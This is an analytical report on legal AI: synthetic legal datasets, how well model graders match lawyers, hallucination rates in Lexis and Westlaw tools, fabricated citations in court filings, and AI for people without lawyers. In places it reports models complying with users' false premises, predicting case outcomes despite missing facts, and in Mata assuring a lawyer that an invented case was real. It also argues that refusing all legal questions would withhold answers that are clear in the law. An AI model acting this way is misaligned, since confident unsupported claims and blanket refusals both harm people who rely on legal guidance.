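A buyer can find out how to handle disagreements between lawyers before paying for thousands of answers. Three lawyers could label 50 questions independently and then explain their differences. If they mostly admit mistakes, the buyer should pay for a second review. If they understood the task differently, the buyer should rewrite the instructions. If each side can cite good legal authority, the buyer should record both positions and stop paying for a tiebreaker.

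Experts probably agree most on questions that a clear text answers, such as deadlines, fees and eligibility limits. Errors on these questions can make someone lose a home or the right to appeal, so legal indeterminacy is a poor reason to stop buying data about them. It is less clear how well lawyers agree on other questions from the public. Yang and colleagues' tasks included no family or immigration law, so their results are weak evidence about how lawyers would grade advice on a custody dispute or an asylum claim.

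## Whether models can write the data and grade the answers

Language models can do much of the legal question writing and answer grading once an expert has set the standard, but they are less reliable when they have to set it themselves.

### From a legal text to a finished question

Synthetic data consists of questions, answers or labels that a model has written. Most projects make it in roughly this way:

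1. A developer chooses a legal text, such as a judgment or part of a statute.
2. A model writes questions that the text answers.
3. The same model or another one writes the answers.
4. A filter, often a second model, removes items that look wrong, repetitive or too easy.
5. An expert checks some or all of the rest.

Projects differ in how much they leave to the model. For *CanLegalRAGBench* (2026), a test on Canadian law, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote only the questions, because the team couldn't get real queries for privacy reasons. The model was given a judgment and a description of a user, and wrote what that user might ask. Experts checked the questions and supplied the answers. The Korean project in *LegalMidm* (2026) had its model write both questions and answers, prompting it for as many pairs as possible based only on the document. The project also had about 16,000 human-curated examples.

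*Autodata* (2026) describes a more automated system, in which software agents write a question and a rubric from a single document. A weaker model attempts the question five times and a stronger one three times, and another model scores the attempts. The agents can then revise the question up to 15 times, aiming for one that the weaker model can't answer.

An early mistake can get through all of these steps. Suppose the source text includes the general 30-day rule for appeals but not the 60-day exception for cases involving federal agencies. A model writes a realistic question about losing a case against the Department of Veterans Affairs and answers "30 days". A filter that compares the answer with the same text will approve it. A search for hard questions could even favour this one, because a weak model that correctly answers "60 days" would fail the faulty rubric. An expert who sees only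 the extract may also approve the answer.

Using a second model to filter out the first model's wrong answers helps less if both make the same mistakes. Suppose 10% of the first model's answers are wrong and the second model keeps 95% of the correct ones. If the second model catches 80% of the wrong answers, 2.3% of the remaining answers are wrong. If it catches only 40%, because it shares many of the first model's misreadings, 6.6% are wrong.

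*CrossLex* (2026), which compares legal systems, required several models to agree on both the answer and the cited authority, but it cautions that such agreement "does not guarantee legal validity". Two legally trained reviewers therefore checked every remaining item independently and settled disagreements using official sources. This produced 6,149 questions.

### ClaimRAG-LAW

*Fine-grained Claim-level RAG Benchmark for Law* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) used GPT-4 to write all the questions and answers in its dataset, ClaimRAG-LAW, and a single legal expert to validate them. The dataset has 317 question-answer pairs, although the paper gives the number as 394 at one point. Of the 317, 149 are in English and concern the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and 168 are in French and concern Luxembourg's Civil Code.

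The team then tested eight systems, which combined two search methods with four language models, including GPT-4. Software split each answer into claims and compared them with the reference answer. Precision is the share of a system's claims that the reference supports, and recall is the share of the reference's claims that the system included.

| Model, with the same search method | Precision, English | Recall, English | Precision, French | Recall, French |
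|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 59.8% | 63.2% | 69.7% | 66.6% |
| GPT-5 | 59.5% | 69.0% | 64.5% | 72.5% |

Das and colleagues rank GPT-4 slightly ahead because they consider precision more important in law. But GPT-4 also wrote the reference answers, and it may tend to include the same points when it answers the questions. If GPT-5 adds a correct point that the reference omits, its precision falls. This would be a form of self-preference, in which a test favours the model that helped make it. Alternatively, GPT-4 may stick closer to the question. Reference answers from lawyers or an unrelated model could separate the two explanations, but the dataset has none. Das and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 may have benefited.

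Another problem is that only one expert reviewed the pairs, so nobody can tell whether a second lawyer would have rejected 2% of them or 20%. The team gave the expert detailed guidelines, a pilot phase and feedback, which probably reduced careless mistakes but could not reveal a misreading that the expert and GPT-4 shared.

The questions are also narrow in type. Of the 317 questions, 268 are general research questions, 13 contain a false premise, and only three depend on the jurisdiction or the date. A model that writes questions from one legal text will naturally produce ones that the text answers, whereas people with a real dispute often don't know which law applies or what facts matter.

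### When model-written labels work

The best evidence for replacing manual labels comes from Smywiński-Pohl and colleagues, who studied how to find sentences in judgments that explain a statutory term. They used an existing dataset in which law students had rated more than 27,000 sentences on 42 terms, from "no value" to "high value". They asked how many sentences people need to label per term, which ones to choose, and whether people need to label any at all.

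They scored each ranking with NDCG, which gives useful sentences more weight near the top. NDCG divides each sentence's value, from 0 to 3, by log₂(*i* + 1), where *i* is the sentence's position, and adds the results. It then divides this total by the total for the best possible order. If three sentences worth 3, 0 and 2 appear in that order, the total is 4.00. The best order would give 4.26, so the score is 0.94.

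| How the system learned to rank sentences | Score for first 10 results | Score for first 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Small model, all student labels | 0.681 | 0.761 |
| Larger model, up to 500 random labels per term | 0.773 | 0.783 |
| Larger model, up to 1,000 random labels per term | 0.779 | 0.790 |
| Larger model, all student labels | 0.790 | 0.786 |
| Qwen 2.5, with guidelines and four examples | 0.777 | 0.853 |

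Labels beyond the first 500 per term improved the larger model very little. Choosing promising sentences first raised the small model's score for the first ten results from 0.548 to 0.679 with up to 1,000 labels per term, but gave the larger model no consistent benefit.

Qwen 2.5, a general open model, did about as well as the trained models on the first ten results and clearly better on the first 100. It rated more than 11,000 sentences in under 18 minutes, which would cost about $4 at the team's quoted rental price. Yet it gave the same label as the students for only 51% of sentences. Many of its mistakes presumably did little harm to the ranking, since a label that is off by one step barely changes the order.

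This is strong evidence against paying people to label thousands of sentences for this task. But every score in the table used the students' ratings as the standard, so the results don't show that the task needs no human labels. Smywiński-Pohl and colleagues still recommend written guidelines and a small set of expert labels, "probably tens" for each term, to check that the model works.

Model-written answers can also be useful for training. In *Domain-Adaptation through Synthetic Data*, Bashir, Khalid and colleagues (2026) generated question-answer pairs from German statutes and filtered them automatically. Models fine-tuned on these pairs did significantly better on German legal questions than the same models without them. The result is encouraging, but outperforming models that lacked this training doesn't show that the pairs are as good as expert answers. When applying the law is a matter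 of arithmetic, a program can compute the answers instead, as it did for the altered tax questions in SARA+.

### How closely model graders match people

In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) compared human and model graders on 22 free-speech cases from the European Court of Human Rights. GPT-5.4 analysed the cases under three sets of instructions. The Court usually proceeds in four steps, asking whether the state interfered with free speech, whether the interference had a legal basis, whether it had a legitimate aim, and whether it was necessary in a democratic society.

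Three senior law students and three models from different developers rated how fully the answers covered each step, on a scale from 1 to 5. They could refer to the Court's own reasoning.

| Who was compared | Agreement on how fully the answers covered each step |
|---|---|
| The students with one another | Alpha 0.09 |
| The model graders with one another | Alpha 0.41 |
| GPT-5.5 with the students' average | Correlation 0.33 |
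| DeepSeek V4 Pro with the students' average | Correlation 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 with the students' average | Correlation 0.16 |

The students' ratings were within one point of each other 87% of the time, but their alpha is very low, mainly because nearly all the ratings were high. Raina and colleagues conclude that the model graders are consistent with one another but can't replace people.

The data are too noisy to support that conclusion firmly. If 0.09 is the reliability of one student, the formula for combining graders gives the average of three students a reliability of only 0.23. Even a perfect grader would then have a correlation of only about √0.23, or 0.48, with that average. GPT-5.5 reached roughly 70% of this limit. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) argues that matching human scores is weak evidence that a model grader works if the human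 scores are themselves unreliable. The students' scores are unreliable enough that a poor match with them is also weak evidence that the model grades badly.

The students and models ranked the three sets of instructions in the same overall order, so a developer could have used either group's scores to choose among them. But the students were most critical of the analysis of necessity, while the models gave their lowest scores to legitimate aim for two of the three sets. A developer who relied on the models to find weaknesses in the answers might have tried to fix the wrong step.

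Several other 2026 papers compare model graders with lawyers, and Nagl collects some of their results. In *BenGER*, which Nagl co-wrote, reviewers graded German case solutions without seeing each other's marks. In *AppellateGen*, four legal experts reviewed model-written appeal judgments in 50 cases. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, a legal expert judged whether selected passages explained the outcomes of 30 human rights cases.

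| What they graded | Models with legal experts | Legal experts with one another |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no criteria, Legal Research Bench | Kappa 0.71 to 0.73 | Kappa 0.64 |
| Practice tasks, PLAWBENCH | Correlation 0.72 to 0.86 | Correlation 0.84 to 0.88 |
| Individual criteria, *LexRubric* | Kappa 0.59 | Not reported |
| Case solutions, *BenGER* | Correlation 0.76 | Intraclass correlation 0.63 |
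| Four qualities of appeal judgments, *AppellateGen* | Correlation 0.45 to 0.77 | Not reported |
| Passages explaining a ruling | Kappa mostly 0.2 to 0.4 | Not applicable: one expert |

Agreement is generally higher where lawyers have written specific criteria for each question. Agreement was much lower in Yang and colleagues' study, where GPT-5.4's rubric scores correlated at only 0.20 with the lawyers' ordering of the answers. The first and fourth rows compare the model with the majority or average of several lawyers, which is less noisy than the single lawyers in the last column, so they don't show that models grade better than lawyers.

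A model can also grade people's answers well and models' answers badly. In *BenGER*, GPT-5.4-mini passed a statistical test of whether it could replace a human reviewer when it graded people's solutions, but failed when it graded models' solutions. The correlation between its marks and the human marks for reaching the correct result fell from 0.76 to 0.62. The sample of reviewers was small, but the finding matters because legal benchmarks mostly grade models' answers.

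Using several graders can help. *GPBam* cites German exam results in which pooling three models raised agreement with expert marks by up to 0.15 over the best single model. But pooling can't recover a view that all the models miss. In the Thai bar exam study, Akarajaradwong and colleagues had 26 models grade the answers on which the three examiners disagreed. Twenty-two models scored in or near the range of the two lenient examiners, and none consistently matched the strict one. Since the grading rules allowed both the lenient and the strict reading, the models' agreement made the question look more settled than it was.

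### Whether a grader needs to know the law

Guha and colleagues' doubt about model graders is, in effect, that the grading is circular. A model can't detect that an answer omits a rule if it hasn't learned the rule itself. It would overrate every model with the same gap, and training on its scores would reinforce the mistake.

There is good evidence that model graders are unreliable without a reference answer. Nagl cites research in which such graders agreed with experts only on questions the graders could answer themselves. In the Thai study, agreement among three strong model graders fell from an alpha of 0.77 to 0.47 when they no longer had the official answer, and when graders disagree, at least one of them is wrong.

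*Beyond Case Law* (2026) gives some support to the usual reply that checking an answer against a source or rubric is easier than producing it. Two of the paper's authors marked GPT-4o's answers using the official answers and relevant legal documents. Their marks agreed with a kappa of 0.88, and the paper notes that the task didn't require specialist legal knowledge. A model grader agreed with the human marks 88.3% of the time. It passed only about 3% of the answers that people had marked wrong but rejected 15% of those they had marked right, and for legal advice, wrongly rejecting an answer is safer than wrongly passing one.

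The Thai results also suggest that a model that does poorly on the exam can still be a decent grader. Grok 4.1 Fast scored 8 out of 30 on the exam and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 16. When they graded with the official answers, their grades matched those of the two lenient examiners about equally well, with average correlations of 0.62 for Grok and 0.59 for GPT-5.4 Pro. This evidence is suggestive at best because there were only 15 answers to grade.

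A model can still grade badly when it has the right answer, though. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested models on the exam for Poland's public procurement appeals board. According to Nagl, a model grader with the official criteria and the correct legal analysis gave three model-written judgments 85 to 90 points out of 100. The human committee gave them 8 to 37 and failed all three for fundamental errors. Committee members said the best drafts looked like real judgments and could seem professional to non-experts. Three judgments are a tiny sample, but the gap in scores is very large.

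Das and colleagues found a similar weakness in software that checks claims against legal text. The software caught nine of the 31 claims that an expert had identified as contradicting the text, and wrongly flagged about 60 others as contradictions. It ran on an old version of GPT-4, so current models may well do better. But contradictions include some of the most harmful errors, such as telling someone they have half as long to appeal as they actually do.

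The circularity argument is therefore mostly right about tasks where the model has to supply the law, such as writing a reference answer from memory, drafting a rubric, or marking open answers without either. Supporters of model graders are mostly right when an expert has already reduced the question to specific checks, such as whether the answer gives 60 days and cites the exception for federal agencies. Models also seem good enough for rewording questions and ranking passages, where one mistake does little damage. A lawyer still needs to review arguments and serious errors that the rubric doesn't cover.

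### How many expert checks are still needed

An expert should check every reference answer in a test, because one wrong answer can lower the score of every model that gets the law right. Checking takes much less time than writing the answers. If two reviewers each spent ten minutes on every one of the 6,149 questions in *CrossLex*, they would need about 2,050 hours between them. Writing that many questions at three hours each would take over 18,000 hours. Ten minutes is a guess, and a long open answer would surely take more.

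Training data can tolerate a few scattered errors, so checking a sample is more reasonable. Sixty random items per field of law are enough to show an error rate below 5% if experts find no errors. Covering 20 fields would take 1,200 checks, or more if the law varies by state.

The most important figure for a grader is how often it passes a wrong answer. Showing that this happens less than 5% of the time takes about 60 wrong answers, and the grader must catch them all. If only one answer in ten is wrong, experts would have to mark about 600 randomly chosen answers to find that many. They could save time by writing wrong answers on purpose, for example by changing "60 days" to "30 days", although deliberate errors may be easier to catch than natural ones.

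Expert marks can also correct a model grader's scores. If *q* is the share of answers the grader passes, *f* the share of wrong answers it passes, and *m* the share of right answers it rejects, the true share of right answers is:

*p* = (*q* − *f*) / (1 − *m* − *f*)

With the figures from *Beyond Case Law*, *q* is 0.621, *f* is 0.032 and *m* is 0.15, so *p* is 0.72, ten points higher than the grader's raw score of 62%. A few hundred expert marks could correct the scores for thousands of answers this way, but only if the grader makes mistakes at the same rate on all of them. The *BenGER* results suggest that it may not, so experts should mark some answers from each model being compared.

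Teams also need to repeat the test when the grader changes. Nagl cites a study of essay grading in which model updates shifted the severity of the marks by up to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. A team can repeat the test with little extra work by reusing its expert-marked answers, provided those answers have stayed out of the new model's training data and the law hasn't changed.

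## What errors reach users, and whether checking catches them

Developers can use expert-marked answers to test a model before they release it. After release, the only check on most legal answers is the person who asked the question. Lawyers have a duty to check, and the invented cases that get them into trouble are the easiest errors to find. It is harder to notice that a real source doesn't support the advice or that a fact is missing, and people without lawyers are badly placed to notice either.

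### How a legal claim can fail

Taranukhin and Shwartz argue that a legal claim needs "warrant", meaning that its source must exist, support the claim, apply to the situation, be current, and have the legal force that the answer gives it. They write warrant as a relation *W*(*c*, *a*, *k*) between a claim *c*, an authority *a* and a context *k*, which includes details such as the jurisdiction, the date and the stage of the case. The same claim and source can therefore be warranted for one user but not for another, as with the 30-day appeal period.

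They apply this test only to consequential claims, so annotators don't have to check every sentence of background. For a tool aimed at the public, a claim is consequential if a reasonable person might act differently because of it. For a lawyer's tool, a claim is consequential if it would need a citation in a memo or brief.

Taranukhin and Shwartz list eight ways an answer can fail, and one answer can fail in several ways at once. Of the examples below, three are invented and five are real errors from 2024. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) reports the real ones, which were found in LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters products.

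| Failure | Example | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | An answer cites a case that no court decided | Looking up the citation |
| Attribution | Westlaw's tool cited a Supreme Court case for the opposite of what the Court held | Reading the case |
| Authority status | Westlaw's tool presented a game company's announcement as the view of the court | Reading who made the statement |
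| Jurisdiction | A tenant in Texas gets a notice period from California law | Checking which state the source covers |
| Temporality | Lexis+ AI described a rule on car searches as good law and cited the case that overturned it | Reading the later case |
| Procedural posture | Lexis+ AI turned a trial court's test for awarding lawyers' fees into a test for appeals | Checking which stage of a case the rule governs |
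| False-premise compliance | Ask Practical Law AI failed to correct a user who was wrong about how a Supreme Court justice had voted | Checking the user's own assumption |
| Epistemic overreach | A model predicts that a tenant will win without knowing what the lease says | Noticing which facts are missing |

Looking up citations reliably catches only the first of these errors. Checking that the source is on the right topic adds little, because a case that held the opposite would also pass. Even comparing each sentence with its source can miss the problem, as with the 30-day answer, which states the general rule accurately.

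Taranukhin and Shwartz predict that their method will find the most additional errors in attribution, authority status, procedural posture and the choice of how to respond. They have not yet tested this prediction on real systems. Their pilot used six deliberately difficult questions and 18 answers they wrote themselves, containing 42 claim-source pairs. The pilot showed that annotators can record these errors separately, but it did not measure any model's error rate.

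A system could avoid most of these failures by refusing all legal questions, but it would also withhold answers that are clear in the law. Taranukhin and Shwartz therefore score how a system responds as well as what it claims. A good response can combine answering, narrowing the claim, asking for a fact, warning, correcting a false premise and declining. For high-risk questions, they would give no credit if the response presents an unsupported deadline or immigration consequence as settled law. This strict rule seems right because otherwise good advice does little for someone who misses a deadline because of the error.

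### Error rates in legal research products

Magesh and colleagues report that Dahl and colleagues (2024) found that general language models hallucinated on 58% to 82% of legal queries on average. Those models answered from memory, and companies selling legal research tools argued that retrieval would fix the problem. In February 2024, a Thomson Reuters executive said that retrieval "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero".

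Magesh and colleagues tested that claim with 202 queries. Eighty were general research questions, some from bar exam preparation. Another 70 depended on the jurisdiction or the date, 30 asked for simple facts about cases, and 22 contained a false premise. The team registered the queries publicly before running them, so it could not choose questions afterwards to make a product look bad. It ran them in March and April 2024, except on Westlaw's tool, which it got access to later and tested in late May.

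Legal experts graded every response by hand. They counted a response as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported something. They counted it as incomplete if it refused, missed the point of the question or gave correct statements without citations.

Lexis+ AI was accurate on 65% of the queries, incomplete on 18% and hallucinated on 17%. Westlaw's tool was accurate on 42%, incomplete on 25% and hallucinated on 33%. Ask Practical Law AI was accurate on 19% and incomplete on 62%, largely because it searched only articles by Thomson Reuters's own lawyers. With 202 queries, the margin of error is about five points for the 17% figure and six to seven points for the 33% figure.

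These rates count incomplete responses, so they understate how often a product hallucinates when it does answer, especially if it often fails to answer. Without those responses, the hallucination rate was about 21% for Lexis+ AI and about 44% for Westlaw's tool. All three products hallucinated less often than GPT-4 did without document retrieval. But direct answers from the two Thomson Reuters tools were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's.

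Some of the errors would be hard for a busy lawyer to catch. Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the tool was designed to hide citations to overruled cases but kept the sentences based on those cases. If so, a feature meant to protect users removed citations from the claims most likely to be wrong. The tool's answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, so they contained more statements that could be wrong and took longer to check.

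Even people who are looking for these errors don't always agree on which responses contain them. A fourth reviewer, working only from the written criteria, relabelled 48 responses and disagreed with the original label on seven. That is good agreement for legal work, but a practising lawyer has less time and no written criteria.

The products have changed a great deal since 2024, so these rates describe older versions. Nobody appears to have repeated the 202 queries on the current ones. Newer work often covers different tasks. For example, *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) covers statutory surveys, which compare the law on one point across many jurisdictions.

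### What the 2026 tests measure

Most 2026 tests of current models report how much of an expert's rubric an answer meets, which is not a hallucination rate.

Vals AI's *Immigration Bench*, updated on 28 October 2026, is the most relevant benchmark for people whose right to stay in a country is at stake. Vals AI built it with the Talent Mobility Fund, a philanthropic programme, using 262 expert-written questions on US immigration law covering seven kinds of user, including employers and university advisers. Claude Fable 5.1 did best of the 25 models, meeting 75.4% of the rubric items on average, but it met every item on only 26.3% of the questions.

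The best score was lower on questions from the most vulnerable users, where the top model met only 63.9% of the items. These users included people with Temporary Protected Status, which lets nationals of countries in crisis stay in the US for a limited time, and people with DACA, which defers the deportation of some who came to the US as children.

The largest gap concerned recent law. The models' answers met 64.0% of the items on established law but only 7.3% of those on rules from 2025 and 2026. Without web search, no model's answer reflected a March 2026 change in how the immigration authorities enforce the rules on checking employees' right to work. Web search helped, but the best model using it still met only 43.1% of the recent items. An ordinary user could not easily notice that an answer was outdated.

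Vals AI concludes that no model is good enough to be trusted with immigration guidance. That is a reasonable warning against relying on a model alone, but the published results include no score for lawyers for comparison. In Vals AI's earlier study of legal research, lawyers scored lower than all four AI products.

Models are also far from reliable in other areas of law. Vals AI reports that on Legal Research Bench, where an answer must meet the whole rubric to pass, the average pass rate was 39.9% for administrative law and 31.1% for civil litigation. The closest figure to a current hallucination rate comes from Drozdov and colleagues' original run, in which 4.3% of answers passed the rubric but cited a bad web address. This leaves out false statements in answers that failed the rubric, so the full rate is probably higher.

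### Lawyers and the duty to verify

The best-known failure occurred in *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York about an injury on a flight. The passenger's lawyers filed a brief that relied on cases and quotations ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it replied that it was. The judge fined the lawyers $5,000, partly because they stood by the cases after the court questioned them.

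Looking up the citations in any legal database would have prevented this, but it would not have been enough in a case the High Court in London decided in June 2025. A claimant's lawyers had cited 45 authorities, 18 of which did not exist. Many of the real ones did not contain the quotations attributed to them or did not support the argument, so deleting the 18 invented cases would have left a filing that passed a citation lookup but was still badly wrong. The claimant had done the research himself with AI tools, and his solicitor had relied on it. The court warned that lawyers who file false material could face contempt proceedings.

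Taranukhin and Shwartz cite news reports from 2026 of further inaccurate citations and misattributed authority in court filings and proposed orders. A proposed order is a draft that a party writes for the judge to sign, so an error in one could become part of a court's ruling.

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with AI hallucinations. It had more than 500 entries by late 2025 and has grown since. Many of the cases involve people representing themselves.

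This count is evidence that the problem is common, but it doesn't measure how often AI-assisted filings contain errors. Calculating that rate requires the total number of such filings, which nobody knows. It also requires a count of all the errors, and the database can include only those that someone noticed and a court then discussed. Five hundred decisions could represent half of 1,000 bad filings or 5% of 10,000. The count can also rise while the tools improve, because more lawyers use AI or because judges have started looking for fake cases.

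The database also gives a distorted picture of which errors are common. An opposing lawyer who can't find a cited case has clear proof that something is wrong, but a brief that overstates what a real case supports looks like ordinary bad argument and may never lead to a ruling about AI.

Lawyers have to verify their work whatever tool they use. In federal court, Rule 11 requires them to make a reasonable inquiry into the law before signing a filing. Magesh and colleagues report that by May 2024, more than 25 federal judges had issued orders requiring lawyers to disclose or limit their use of AI. Under the ABA's Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024, the general duty of competence applies to AI tools, and the amount of checking required depends on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer who has tested a tool on a sample of contracts and found its summaries accurate may not have to review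 each remaining contract by hand.

Checking a sample is sensible for repetitive work, where the sample is some guide to the rest. It helps little with legal arguments, because 20 correct citations don't show that the 21st supports its point. For a filing, someone has to open each source and read enough of it to see what the court decided.

There is little evidence on how many errors lawyers catch by checking. If a lawyer asked a tool 200 questions a year and it hallucinated on 17% of them, 34 answers would be flawed. If the lawyer caught 90% of those, three or four would still get through each year. The 90% is a guess, and a tired lawyer who checks only that the cases exist would catch far fewer.

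### When people leave out the important facts

People without legal training often don't know which facts matter. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LexPilot* with 16 undergraduates, half of them law students. Each read about a real Chinese civil case for two minutes, then wrote from memory to a legal assistant as if they were the person suing. The two groups' messages were similar in length, but the law students included 86.6% of the key facts and the others 68.1%. The groups were very small, and people with a real dispute would know the events far better than these students did, though that wouldn't tell them which events the court will care about.

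The team then gave three advanced models messages with important facts missing. In just 4.2% to 7.3% of cases, the models told the user that the facts were insufficient. In 34.4% to 41.3%, they simply predicted the outcome. A citation check would not catch this epistemic overreach, because the law in the answer may be correct.

Zhang, Li and colleagues based their main benchmark on 432 Chinese judgments and wrote two versions of each consultation, one complete and one without facts that the court's decision depended on. They told ten models to ask for any missing facts they needed. The best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 0.72 out of 1 for telling the two versions apart, where random guessing would score about 0.5. When required to ask a question, it asked at least one that was relevant and answerable in 74% of cases.

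Asking for missing facts generally improved the models' predictions of how the court had ruled, but their scores still averaged 23.84% lower than with complete facts. A model that scored 0.60 with complete facts would fall to about 0.46. The team deliberately removed decisive facts, so the loss would be smaller for a user who forgot something minor. But the user was another model that had the missing facts and answered when asked, which real people may not do.

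DLawBench, in which a model interviews a simulated client and writes a memo, shows what happens over a conversation of up to ten turns. Zhang and colleagues tested 26 models, with other models as graders. GPT-5.5 came first, with these scores out of 1:

| What the test measured | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|
| Collecting the facts of the case | 0.837 |
| Asking the questions that experts thought necessary | 0.576 |
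| Treating the facts correctly in the memo | 0.583 |
| Dealing with the legal issues that experts listed | 0.541 |
| Making only claims that the conversation supported | 0.934 |

The combined score for legal reasoning, which averages the third and fourth rows, was 0.562. The score in the last row is high, so the model invented little. Its main errors were failing to ask questions, accepting the client's account and missing legal issues. In the case of the injured factory worker, a model might write a careful memo on whether the employer applied pressure, without asking about the dates that made the settlement grossly unfair. The memo would contain nothing made up but would still lead the worker to make the wrong argument.

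Models did worse with clients who deferred to the lawyer or were reluctant to talk. People may hold back out of shame or fear, particularly if they have been abused, so these clients probably resemble many of the people who need help most. Models newer than GPT-5.5 may well interview better, but *LexPilot*, which includes more recent models, suggests that the problem remains.

Other groups have started to test the same skill. In November 2026, Scale AI and a Singapore government agency released a benchmark of 1,860 scenarios under Singapore law. Sehwag (2026) explains in *Scale and Singapore's IMDA Advance AI Evaluation with New Legal Reasoning Benchmark* that applying the law to someone's circumstances includes knowing when to ask questions before reaching a conclusion.

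### Directing people to local help

A model that can't solve someone's problem could still refer them to a person who can. Vals AI and NextLadder Ventures, which funds technology for people on low incomes, tested 23 models on this. EconoTimes reported the evaluation in *AI Legal Benchmark Finds Local Referrals Lag Behind Legal Explanations* on 10 November 2026.

Legal aid experts helped develop 504 scenarios about state law in California, Louisiana, Maryland, New York, Texas and Virginia. The published results use 252 of them, an average of 42 per state, and the rest are kept for private testing. GPT-5 played the person seeking help. The models being tested could search the web and ask questions, and an automated grader scored each conversation against rubrics written by experts.

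The models met 78% to 87% of the criteria for explaining the law, but only 30% to 50% of those for identifying a specific service, such as a local legal aid group or a court's self-help centre. For 21 of the 23 models, at least 70% of final responses included a national directory. A directory is some help, but a tenant with a court date next week still has to work out which of the listed programmes covers their county and takes eviction cases.

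Qwen 3.8 Max had the highest overall score, 76.37%, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Wonder Full were less than two points behind, which is within the margin of error. No model reached 80%, the threshold Vals AI had set for a dependable first contact. That threshold is a judgment, and a model just below it can still be useful. The scores may also be somewhat inflated, because GPT-5 probably describes a legal problem more clearly than a frightened tenant would. They measure whether a response met experts' standards, not whether anyone went on to find a lawyer or keep their home.

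### Imperfect advice or none

Many of these people would otherwise get no legal help. EconoTimes cites a 2022 study by the Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the US. It found that low-income Americans received no help or not enough for 92% of their substantial civil legal problems. Legal aid organisations turned away 49% of requests because they lacked resources. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026) similarly argues that public AI tools in Britain could offer information cheaply, at any hour and in several languages, to people whom existing services don't reach.

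A simple calculation shows when imperfect advice is better than none. Let *b* be the chance that someone would take the right step on their own. Let *p* be the chance that a model gives the right answer and *w* the chance that it gives a wrong one. The rest of the time, its answer is no use and changes nothing. If people always follow a clear answer, their chance of taking the right step with the model is:

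*p* + (1 − *p* − *w*)*b*

This is higher than *b* whenever *b* is less than *p*/(*p* + *w*), the share of clear answers that are right. Using the 2024 figures, that threshold is 79% (0.65/0.82) for Lexis+ AI and 56% for Westlaw's tool. Someone with a 30% chance of answering correctly alone would therefore gain from either tool, while someone with a 90% chance would lose from both. If a model refuses every question, *p* and *w* are zero and the user's chance of being right stays at *b*.

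These figures come from lawyers' questions and old products, so they only illustrate the method. They can't be replaced with the 2026 rubric scores, which don't separate wrong answers from incomplete ones. That distinction matters more to a member of the public than to a lawyer, who would check the answer either way.

The calculation also treats every wrong step as equally bad. Sometimes acting on bad advice is much worse than doing nothing. A person without immigration status who applies for something they don't qualify for could draw the attention of the authorities and end up in deportation proceedings. In an eviction case, by contrast, doing nothing often means losing automatically, so an imperfect answer that gets the tenant to file a response or attend the hearing may do a lot of good. The calculation also understates the harm when a confident but false answer stops someone from calling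 a legal aid office that would have helped them.

The case for using a model seems strong for explaining a court letter, preparing questions for an adviser or finding out that a deadline exists. It is much weaker for deciding whether to give up a claim or send an application to the immigration authorities when nobody with legal training has looked at the facts.

### How much of the error comes from scarce data

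The main cause of the court incidents was careless use. The lawyers in *Mata* could have found out that their cases were fake without a better-trained model. More expert data might lead models to invent fewer cases, but lawyers could still fail to read the real ones.

The errors in legal research products came more from poor retrieval and from misreading the retrieved text than from a shortage of legal text. Lexis+ AI and Westlaw's tool had access, in principle, to all the documents they needed. When Magesh and colleagues asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases, Lexis+ AI relied on a source about moral turpitude, a different concept with a similar name. Labelled pairs of questions and passages, like the ones Ross Intelligence wanted, could help with such mistakes, but would probably help less when a tool found the right case and reported the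 opposite of its holding. Magesh and colleagues could not trace most errors to a single cause, because the products are closed and failures often had several causes.

On immigration, the 25 models combined met about 93% of what the experts wanted, while the best single model met 75.4%. So for roughly 70% of the items the best model missed, at least one other model succeeded. Some of those successes may have been luck, but most of the missing knowledge was evidently available to developers somewhere.

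On items about recent rules, however, the 25 models together met only about 29%. The best model with web search did better, which suggests that lack of access to current sources was a large part of the problem, but it still missed more than half. Vals AI attributes the gap partly to knowledge being scattered across agencies' policy memos, immigration courts and lawyers' experience of how officials decide cases. This is a real shortage of data, but a fixed set of expert answers would do little to end it, because the answers would go out of date as quickly as the rules.

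Local referrals also require current information about which office serves a county, what cases it takes and whether it is accepting clients. Legal aid groups already have most of this information, and keeping it in a form that models can search would cost far less than writing thousands of reference answers.

The shortage of expert data probably matters most when users leave out facts. Court judgments contain facts that a judge has already sorted, and very little public text shows a good lawyer drawing out the facts from a confused client. Evidence is mixed on whether training models on legal data helps. LegalOne-8B, the small legal model, was better than all five open general models in *LexPilot* at recognising when a consultation was incomplete. In DLawBench, where it had to conduct the whole interview and write the memo, it came last of the 26 models, with a score of 0.076 for legal reasoning.

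Learning to ask more questions would not be enough. In the Vals AI immigration test, models that asked more questions earned credit for finding facts, but their legal guidance was no better. In DLawBench, GPT-5.5 missed only 16% of the facts but left 46% of the legal issues unresolved, so missing facts can explain only part of its errors. Training examples would therefore have to show how an expert uses the client's reply as well as how the expert gets it. Such examples are among the most expensive to make, and most real ones are confidential.
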